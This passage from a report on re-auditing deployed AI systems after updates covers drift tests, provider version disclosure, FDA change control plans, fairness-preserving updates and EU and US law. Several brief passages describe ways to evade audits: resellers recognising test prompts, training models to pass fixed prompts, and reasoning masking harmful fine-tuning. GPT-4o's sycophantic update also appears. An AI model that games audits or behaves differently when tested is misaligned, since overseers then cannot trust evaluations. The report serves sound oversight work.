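These weaknesses matter less if the deployer uses an alarm only as a reason to investigate further. At the average rate in the log probability study, a deployer with one rented model would investigate slightly less than one alarm a year, whereas repeating Facchini's audit every month would take 12 rounds a year, each of 5,400 calls. The alarm would also come sooner than a monthly audit, since hourly requests over one full day before the change and one full day after it are enough to show a large shift.

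Suppose the retailer's monitor raises an alarm on a Tuesday. The retailer could respond in stages:

1. Repeat the test with new requests, to rule out chance or a short disruption.
2. Look for an announcement from the provider with a matching date. Abraham and Bucknall examine whether providers' disclosures are good enough for this.
3. Run the behavioural shift test on the audited property, such as correct refund advice, with answers saved from the March audit for comparison.
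4. Repeat the full audit if the property has shifted, or if the provider has replaced the model.

If the behavioural test finds no change, the retailer should work out how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan recommends reporting this limit whenever a test finds no drift. In Kaplan's measurements, most of the noise came from variability in the tested model, not from the AI model that scored it, so adding questions improved precision more than a better scorer would have.

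Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can hide a shift. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, up to three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This was one small model with deliberately bad training data, but the follow-up should still test the model with reasoning on and off, because doing so takes little extra effort and a deployer may later reduce reasoning to save money. The cheap tests often switch reasoning off, so an alarm may reflect a shift that users with reasoning on don't see.

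In a full audit, experienced testers usually follow up whatever looks suspicious, which violates the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the betting approach to this situation. It lets auditors choose each test based on earlier results and stop at any time without increasing the risk of a false finding.

These tests cannot replace scheduled audits, because they miss filters, rare faults and anything else that doesn't change the answers to their prompts. A sensible rule would be to repeat the audit after a confirmed change or a fixed period, whichever comes first.

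### What tests of the bare model miss

Tests of the API would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, and they miss changes to the retailer's own system for the same reason. If someone puts a wrong returns policy into the document collection, or the courier changes its tool, log probability tracking and B3IT will correctly show no change in the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the retrieval system, the tool environment and the rules on refusals among the parts of a deployed system that can drift.

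The auditor can send test questions through the finished assistant instead. The behavioural shift test works well here because it needs only answers and a scorer, but the auditor then learns less about the cause of an alarm. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a test to check companies that resell access to other companies' models. It prompts a model 250 times to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, for less than five cents. The test separated 16 models from one another very well, but configuration changes could also make it report a mismatch when the model was correct. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test alone can't distinguish a substituted model from added retrieval, tools or other software.

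Running one test on the bare model and another on the whole assistant helps narrow down the cause of a change. If both sets of results change in the same week, the most likely cause is the model. If only the assistant's results change, the retailer should first check its own prompt, documents and tools, using the saved passages and tool fingerprints from the last audit. The model could still be the cause, because an update might affect refund advice without affecting the answer to "x".

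The tests also have to reach the same service that customers use. Miao and colleagues point out that a reseller could recognize test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Ordinary questions about returns, sent from an ordinary customer account, would be much harder to recognize as tests.

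## What providers disclose when they change a system

Outside tests rarely show what changed in a provider's model, so when a test raises an alarm, the retailer depends on the provider's announcements. Providers publish a lot about new models, including prices and long safety reports, but much less about changes to models already in use. An outsider usually can't tell whether a safety report covers the version that answered a particular request.

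### The chain of custody

A security report on ordinary software can include a hash of the file it covers. Anyone with a copy of the file can recompute the hash and check whether the report applies. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that hosted AI systems lack a reliable equivalent. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that model name i returns in context c, which can include the date, the user and the region. An audit of configuration s under that name covers a set of contexts C only if

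$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

An employer who relies on a bias audit for a year needs it to apply on every day of that year. If the provider can change the system without telling the employer, the audit may still accurately describe the version that was tested, but the employer can't tell whether that version is still in use.

Abraham and Bucknall call the missing link between an API's answers and safety evaluations a chain of custody. An outsider should be able to identify the exact version that produced an answer and find that version's safety evaluation. For this to work, the evaluation must name a fixed version, and there must be a way to confirm that the same version answered the request.

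### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published preliminary results from their Silent Updates Scorecard, which covers nine model providers and seven companies that host other developers' models. One rater answered 29 questions about each provider, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the providers independently.

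| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety metrics | 7 of 9 |
| Documents versions that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider link an API answer to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
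| Discloses the exact version behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list, so its score may reflect limited access as well as limited disclosure. Four other criteria applied to hosts, and six of the seven hosts met three of them.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 provided a full chain of custody. The study also ran four small tests of deployed models, one of which sent the same prompts with deterministic settings over 30 days. The tests showed that behaviour could vary over time, between languages and between hosts of the same DeepSeek model. The study could not determine what caused these differences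 because there was no public link to a specific evaluated version.

Both reviews used only public information, so the companies may have complete internal records. The zero in the scorecard also depends on a strict standard of proof, as the GPT-5 and Anthropic cases show.

### Linking GPT-5 to its safety report

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 refers to a fast model called gpt-5-main and a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, but API customers request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall tried to match the safety scores in the card to a snapshot and couldn't, because OpenAI didn't specify in the card which one it tested.

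According to the card, the API gives access to the thinking model, so the scores for gpt-5-thinking probably come from the dated snapshot or something close to it. But nothing public rules out that OpenAI tested a slightly earlier version. OpenAI's usage policies don't settle this, because they apply to the whole service and not to particular versions.

The link is weaker still for ChatGPT users, because a router chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as when users switch models, so the share of questions each model answers can change even if neither model has changed since OpenAI evaluated it.

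In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of gpt-5-main so that published results would stay reproducible. The user didn't mind if OpenAI kept any built-in system prompt secret, as long as the behaviour stayed fixed. However, dated snapshots are temporary. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, after which outsiders won't be able to repeat tests of it through the standard API.

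### Names that move to new models

DeepSeek announces its updates more clearly, but customers can't reliably tell from a model's name which version they are getting. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases behind the alias deepseek-chat, from 17 May 2024 to 1 December 2025. They were about two months apart on average, with gaps ranging from one week to five months.

DeepSeek logged each release with a version and a date, so a customer who followed the log would have known when to repeat an audit of deepseek-chat. The log would not have shown whether safety had changed, because none of its ten entries includes a safety result, although several link to further documentation.

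Auditors can't assume that a name with a version number always refers to the same model. DeepSeek changed the model behind deepseek-v4-flash twice in six weeks. On 31 July 2026 it replaced the preview model with one of the same size that had gone through new post-training. On 10 September it retired that model and temporarily redirected the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

### Versions that stay fixed

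Anthropic comes closest to fully linking its evaluation results to a specific model ID. It promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that any updated version gets a new ID. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot.

A customer who trusts Anthropic can therefore link claude-opus-4-7 to its safety report. Abraham and Bucknall still score the link as missing because outsiders can't verify it. That standard is defensible for a regulator, but it groups Anthropic with companies that don't name the evaluated version at all. Some of the report's dangerous-capability results are also the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards, so they don't all describe the released model.

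The promise doesn't cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling software. Anthropic can change these without changing the model ID, and acknowledges that doing so occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. An audit of refusals depends on the safety classifiers as well as the weights, so it can become inaccurate even if the model ID stays the same.

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can record the hash and later request the same version. This shows that a commercial service can offer fixed versions, but the auditor still has to trust Replicate to run the software that matches the hash.

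OpenAI's closest equivalent is a field called system_fingerprint, which comes with answers from its older API and is meant to identify the configuration of the servers. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The GPT-4.1 snapshot that Facchini audited returned 163 different fingerprints, and the most common one accounted for only 8.4% of answers. If pₖ is the share of answers with fingerprint k, the chance that two randomly chosen answers have the same one is

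$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k = 8.4\%$$

An auditor who compared two answers from that period would therefore have seen different fingerprints more than nine times in ten. The model didn't necessarily behave in 163 different ways. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the field represents, and Ristea and Mavroudis didn't test whether behaviour changed with it. Either way, the field changes too often for an auditor to use it to decide when to repeat an audit. OpenAI now lists it as deprecated.

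Ristea and Mavroudis propose a stronger method called attestation. The provider would run the model in a protected area of its hardware that signs each answer and ties the signature to the exact weights and settings in use. An auditor could check the signature without seeing the weights. The provider would have to cooperate and set the system up honestly, and the infrastructure for commercial scale doesn't yet exist. Attestation would record even trivial changes, so auditors would still need a rule for deciding which changes matter. Separate records for the weights, system prompt and filters would make that decision easier.

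### Notice before a model disappears

Providers promise some notice before they retire a model. Facchini analysed 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of six companies, as they stood on 29 October 2026. One person classified the passages with help from a language model. The table compares the promised notice for generally available models with what happened in particular cases.

| Company | Minimum notice promised | Example |
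|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1: no retirement before September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: removal date only |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |

OpenAI, for GPT-4.1, and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI allows itself a shorter period if safety or compliance requires it, but Facchini found no such reason given for GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5. Google promises no minimum notice for stable models, yet it gave more notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash than OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1. Providers may therefore give more or less notice than their written minimums suggest.

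Three months is long enough to repeat an automated test like Facchini's, which took about an hour for one model. It may be too short for a customer that has to choose a replacement model, adapt its software and hire an independent auditor. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes. The notice periods appear in documentation, which providers can edit at any time.

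Retirement notices also leave out changes to a model that stays in service. Facchini found that providers date the replacement and retirement of models but often don't date changes in how they serve them. Deployers can at least automate the check for retirement dates. OpenAI's list of available models has an optional field for the shutdown date, which the retailer's software could read every morning.

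Another host sometimes still offers a model after its developer has retired it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own API. An auditor could use that time to repeat old tests, though differences between the hosts might affect the results.

### Contracts that discourage testing

When providers don't disclose enough, outsiders have to rely on their own tests, but contracts can discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking, although it has the second-highest transparency score. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, and they could plausibly apply these clauses to benchmarking.

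These broader clauses are less restrictive than Cohere's. Facchini published tests of models from four of the five companies that use them. But competitors risk losing access. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports cited by Abraham and Bucknall listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors, researchers and people working on governance. It could require testers to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The commercial condition could exclude the independent auditors that New York employers hire, because they are paid for their work. Notification should come after the test, because a provider that knew in advance could treat the test requests differently.

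### Three triggers for disclosure

Rules often require a company to act after a "material" or "substantial" change but don't define either word in terms of the system's behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of re-audit trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Re-evaluate the system fully |
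| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component change | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

To see how these would work together, suppose the retailer's assistant runs on a DeepSeek model and the retailer adds web search as a new retrieval source. DeepSeek has offered this option to API customers since 13 November 2026. DeepSeek's own service runs the searches and adds the results to the model's input.

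The component trigger applies immediately, even if no answer changes. The log entry would give the date and describe the new source. The proposal is aimed mainly at providers of hosted APIs, so it would have to be extended to deployers to cover this change, which the retailer made. If DeepSeek later changed how its search engine ranks pages, DeepSeek would have to log that. The proposal doesn't specify whether every new web page counts as a change. Logging each one would be impossible, so it would make sense for the rule to cover the search system and its settings, with regular tests to detect the effects of new pages.

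The retailer would then rerun its fixed prompts with search on and off. If the answers differed by more than the threshold, it would have to update its documentation. The threshold should allow for ordinary variation between repeated runs.

The capability trigger requires a test of refusals. Suppose the assistant refused 490 of 500 harmful requests before the change and refuses 470 afterwards, and the rule requires a full re-evaluation if refusals fall by more than 3 percentage points. Treating the two runs as independent, the fall in percentage points is

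$$4 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.94 \times 0.06}{500}} \approx 4 \pm 2.4$$

The measured fall is above the threshold, but the true fall could be as small as 1.6 points. A rule based on the measured figure would require a re-evaluation, while one based on 95% confidence that the fall exceeds 3 points would require it only if the retailer used about 2,900 requests in each run. The first rule is better for safety because under the second, companies could avoid a re-evaluation by running small tests.

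### Thresholds, gaming and silence

Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and don't try to settle how large they should be. This is a substantial gap because the thresholds determine how many updates require a new evaluation. A company could also avoid a new evaluation by dividing one large change into several small ones. Five updates that each lowered refusals by 2 points would all stay under a 3-point limit, although together they would lower refusals by 10 points. Comparing each update with the last audited version, instead of the previous update, would prevent this.

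Providers could also train their models to do well on the fixed prompts while behaviour on other prompts changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, but acknowledge that neither would eliminate the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis would add private prompts that change over time, sent from varied accounts and locations. These work like the unpublished questions in a re-audit.

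Providers have legitimate reasons not to announce every change in advance. A company that discovers a way around its safety filter should fix the filter before publishing details that could help attackers. Some fixes are also urgent. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI edited the model's system prompt the same night the problem became clear. A rule requiring a full evaluation first would have left users with the worse version for longer.

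These are good reasons to delay an announcement or leave out details, but they don't justify never disclosing the change. The component trigger requires disclosure within a fixed period, so a provider could make an urgent repair first and log it afterwards. The entry could state that a safety filter changed on a certain date without revealing what it blocks, which would still help an auditor decide which old results to check.

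The burden on providers is a more serious objection to announcing everything. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the proposal because it would add compliance work, expose them to more audits and reduce their flexibility. Ristea and Mavroudis note that providers routinely change their systems for maintenance, to manage capacity or to try an update on some users first. If providers sent a notice for each of these changes, most customers would receive too many to read. A searchable log would be more useful, with direct notices only for changes that pass the drift or capability threshold. Abraham and Bucknall point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes and re-evaluating products.

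## Approving future changes in advance

Abraham and Bucknall's triggers apply once a system has changed. A regulator can also approve a plan for future changes that sets out which ones are acceptable and how the developer must test them. One approval then covers a defined set of later versions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves such plans for medical AI.

### The FDA's change control plans

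The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again. The median review of an AI-enabled device took 162 days in 2024 (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 2025). Most manufacturers leave their models unchanged after authorization.

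A predetermined change control plan removes the wait for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued that August. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same three parts that the FDA's December 2024 version explains in detail:

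- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, why, and how often. The FDA recommends including only a limited number, all of which the manufacturer can test.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

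Each change in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had looked beneficial alone, which is a good argument for assessing changes together. The FDA also recommends comparing every new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

If an update fails its tests because of something in the plan itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. Departing from the plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then seize it or seek an injunction.

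Under the plan, the manufacturer still has to test every update, but the FDA doesn't check the results before release and doesn't intend to review them later. This is a weaker check than a new independent audit because the company that wants to release the update also decides whether it has passed.

### Changes that need a new submission

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices:

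| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects unstable patients | Retraining to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity | A claim that it predicts instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more phones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
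| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator example is the most useful one for auditors because it shows that approval covers a change only if the manufacturer carries out the promised test. The plan listed the change, but the manufacturer could not run that test, so the approval no longer applied.

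### An update to Fibresolve

One device with such a plan is Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024. Version 2 adds a second model, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share without it whom the software rules out.

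| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The protocol required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure. Version 2 passed easily, because even the lower ends of the intervals are close to zero. But the study doesn't establish that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

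The 10-point margin is generous for a device that finds only 41% of cases. With the same uncertainty, a measured 5-point fall in sensitivity would also have passed. Whoever approves a plan should therefore examine the margin as closely as the list of changes.

The study also reused data from the patients whose results had supported the original authorization. The developers didn't train either version on that data, but reusing one test set for every update makes it easier to select updates that happen to work well for those patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, the manufacturer, so independent evidence from new patients would be more convincing.

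### Few plans, and little on generative AI

Most manufacturers don't use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois et al., 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

Almarie and colleagues counted 28 plans among 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). If both counts are right, only 15 plans came from 2023 and 2025 combined, so the two teams may have counted differently. Public information about the plans is also incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for only 72% of the devices with plans.

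The numbers are probably low partly because manufacturers can't predict their changes well enough. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses similar plans for Europe, points out that developers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate changes when they apply. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exemption for changes foreseen at the first assessment.

The FDA hasn't settled how the plans should work for generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use the technology. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper isn't even draft guidance, and that its ideas for controlling devices already on the market may require new legal powers. Many generative AI devices would depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company develops and updates.

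According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of options for such updates. These range from having the manufacturer only document the change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorization first. Change control plans are one possible mechanism.

The FDA also raised the idea of a file about a foundation model that could support reviews of devices built on it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorize any use of the model, and that device makers would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective. Comments closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

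### Updates that preserve fairness

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies a mathematical version of the same problem. The auditor sees a sample of a model's decisions, learns which kinds of model the owner might switch to, and works out which of these would keep the audited property the same.

The property they mainly study is statistical parity, a measure of group fairness. Suppose the retailer uses a model to approve or refuse refunds, and the auditor compares customers who write in English with customers who write in Spanish. The measure is the gap between the two approval rates:

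$$\mu(f) = \left|P(f(x)=1 \mid x \in X_0) - P(f(x)=1 \mid x \in X_1)\right|$$

Here f is the model, f(x) = 1 means that it approves request x, and X₀ and X₁ are the sets of requests in each language. A gap of zero means that the model approves requests in both languages at the same rate, though it may still approve the wrong ones.

An admissible update is any model in the set F that the retailer has told the auditor it might use. An update f is property-preserving if its gap differs from that of the audited model f₀ by no more than a tolerance ε:

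$$|\mu(f) - \mu(f_0)| \le \epsilon$$

If no model in F has the same gap as f₀, Ajarra and Basu measure from the model in F that comes closest.

In this invented example, the retailer is considering four updates and the tolerance is 2 percentage points:

| Model | English approved | Spanish approved | Gap (points) | Property-preserving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 70% | 66% | 4 | |
| Update A | 80% | 76% | 4 | Yes |
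| Update B | 71% | 64% | 7 | No |
| Update C | 66% | 70% | 4 | Yes |
| Update D | 69% | 68% | 1 | No |

The retailer could adopt update A without a new fairness audit, even though the update approves many more refunds. Update B fails because it widens the gap too much. The results for C and D are less sensible. C now favours Spanish speakers but still passes, because the measure doesn't depend on which group is ahead. D fails even though it is fairer than the audited model.

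A real audit standard would more likely set a maximum gap. With a limit of 6 points, A, C and D would pass and B would fail. An auditor who cares which group is ahead should also record the direction of the gap.

### How many decisions the auditor needs

The rates in the table are exact, but an auditor has to estimate them. With 500 requests in each language, the margin of error for a gap is about 6 points, which is too large to distinguish A from B. A margin of 2 points requires about 4,200 requests in each language, and a margin of 1 point requires about 16,700.

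Ajarra and Basu's main theorem extends this reasoning to a whole set of models. To find one suitable update and estimate its gap to within ε, the auditor needs a number of decisions that is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\text{SP}(F)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The algorithm needs roughly this many, multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor. Halving the tolerance therefore makes the audit at least four times as large. An unbalanced sample must also be larger. If only 10% of the requests are in Spanish, the upper bound is 2.8 times what it would be with equal numbers.

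SP(F) is the statistical parity dimension, which measures how many different ways the models in F can treat the two groups. If SP(F) is infinite, no sample is large enough. It is never larger than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of models is, which determines how many examples it takes to learn a model from that class.

Auditing the gap can be easier than learning the model because the auditor needs to know how many requests the model approves in each group, not which ones. For example, a simple class of models that separates approvals from refusals with a straight line can decide two English requests and one Spanish request in eight ways. But approving only the first English request produces the same gap as approving only the second. Ajarra and Basu count five patterns that differ in how they treat the groups, so the SP dimension is log₂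 5, or about 2.3, compared with a VC dimension of 3.

The saving in that example is small, and Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that auditing and learning need the same number of samples up to constant factors. For a finite list of models, they state that their audit needs more samples than learning. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that fairness audits need few samples.

For a list of N models, their bound is proportional to

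$$\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{8N}{\delta}$$

where δ is the accepted risk that the audit is wrong. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 47,000 decisions for four models and 86,000 for a thousand. These are worst-case figures, but they show that a longer list adds much less to the cost than a stricter tolerance does.

The main theorem also covers only the search for one acceptable update. Ideally, an auditor approving updates in advance would identify all of them. Ajarra and Basu call this strong auditing. It is generally intractable when the set of models is infinite, so they test a random selection from the set instead.

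They tried this on one dataset about criminal reoffending and one about students' grades, replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the reoffending data and 0.8 on the student data, both more than the half-point tolerance they had set. They suggest applying the method to language models but did not test any.

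### The stricter manipulation-proof requirement

Ajarra and Basu contrast their approach with that of Yan and Zhang (2022), who required audits to be manipulation-proof. Under that requirement, the owner may update the model only if the new version answers a set of audit questions the same way as the old one. The set is large enough to reconstruct the model almost completely, so the owner can hardly change anything.

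Update A shows the difference. It preserves the gap exactly, but it approves 80% of English requests instead of 70%, so it must decide at least 10% of them differently. Even if the auditor used only 50 randomly chosen English requests, the chance that A would match the old model on all of them is at most

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

The stricter rule would therefore almost certainly block an update that does not harm the audited property. But it is easy to enforce, because anyone with the old questions and answers can check the new model. Ajarra and Basu's approach gives the owner more freedom but depends on the owner describing the possible updates honestly.

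### General-purpose systems

Both the FDA's plans and Ajarra and Basu's method need a bounded set of changes and a measurable property, and the retailer's assistant may have neither. The provider of the rented model decides when to retrain it and rarely discloses how, so the retailer couldn't write the data and retraining sections the FDA expects. A plan that permitted "any future model from this provider" would set no real limit on changes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an FDA plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

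Ajarra and Basu's bounds lead to the same problem. If the set F had an SP dimension of a million, which is modest for models with billions of weights, a tolerance of 5 points would require roughly 400 million decisions.

Choosing what to measure is also hard. Fibresolve gives one kind of answer, which doctors can compare with a confirmed diagnosis. A general-purpose assistant has many properties that matter, and an update can preserve one while changing others. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with identical scores on a standard set of questions often differed substantially in deception or discrimination. If OpenAI had written a change plan for GPT-4o around its existing tests, the sycophantic update could have passed, because none of those tests measured sycophancy.

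New abilities are also hard to approve in advance. In the FDA's monitor example, retraining happened to make the model able to predict instability, and the manufacturer needed a new submission before claiming that ability. But users of a general-purpose assistant will find and use new abilities whether or not anyone advertises them.

The best reply to these objections is to approve a narrow use instead of a general-purpose model. The retailer can limit its assistant to orders and returns, pin the model and tools to fixed versions, and measure how often it gives the correct refund decision. It could then agree on a plan like this with its auditor:

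| Planned change | Required test | What needs a new audit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited returns rules | Questions about the edited rules, plus a sample of old ones | Documents on a new subject |
| A switch to one of two named model snapshots | All refund cases, harmful requests and unpublished questions | Any other model |
| A new version of the parcel-tracking tool | Replayed calls and complete customer conversations | A tool that can take new actions |

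This makes the set of changes finite and gives each one a result the auditor can check. The two snapshots already exist, so the auditor can test both before the retailer needs either. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the auditor can approve only the test, as the FDA does. Someone still has to run that test when the model is released.

The auditor should keep the unpublished questions, and the retailer should run the full set of tests on any combination of changes it plans to release together. The plan would not cover changes in how the provider serves the model, so the retailer would still need a monitor to detect them.

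The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a plan to return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. A retailer that runs a downloaded model can keep the old weights for this purpose, but one that rents a model can return to a pinned snapshot only until the provider retires it. That retailer's plan should therefore name a replacement that the auditor has already tested, preferably from another provider.

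## What the law requires when a system changes

A plan like the retailer's is voluntary, but for some AI systems the law also determines what must happen after a change. The main rules in the EU, New York and California have different triggers, and two of the five rules described below had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers a duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
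| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's seller, or whoever substantially modifies it | A substantial modification | 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | A new model, or a very large modification | 2 August 2025 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | A year since the last bias audit | July 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A new or substantially modified frontier model | 1 January 2026 |
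| New York State's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new or substantially modified frontier model | 1 January 2027 |

### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs as an example. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and documentation. Providers of hiring tools do this assessment themselves. Under the Act, the provider is the company that sells the system under its own name, which is often not the company that trained the model, so this report calls it the vendor.

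A substantially modified system is legally a new system and needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it happens after the system is on the market, was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The new assessment is required even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, which reproduces the provision.

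The new assessment may take less work than the first. Schnurr cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect.

In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. Schnurr leaves open whether smaller changes do too, such as retraining on the latest year of applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, or a vendor's switch to a newer underlying model. Lowering the cut-off can change who gets an interview even when the code and training data stay the same.

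An update can pass this test and still cause problems in another system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update improves the first system's accuracy for elderly patients. The second system now receives a different distribution of scores and may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has modified it.

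Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't seem to require the deployer to tell the vendor about the modification.

### Foreseen changes and monitoring

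The definition excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment. Systems that keep learning after release have a further exemption, but Recital 128 limits it to changes that the provider determined in advance and assessed. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that the vendor of a hiring tool approves its own list of changes.

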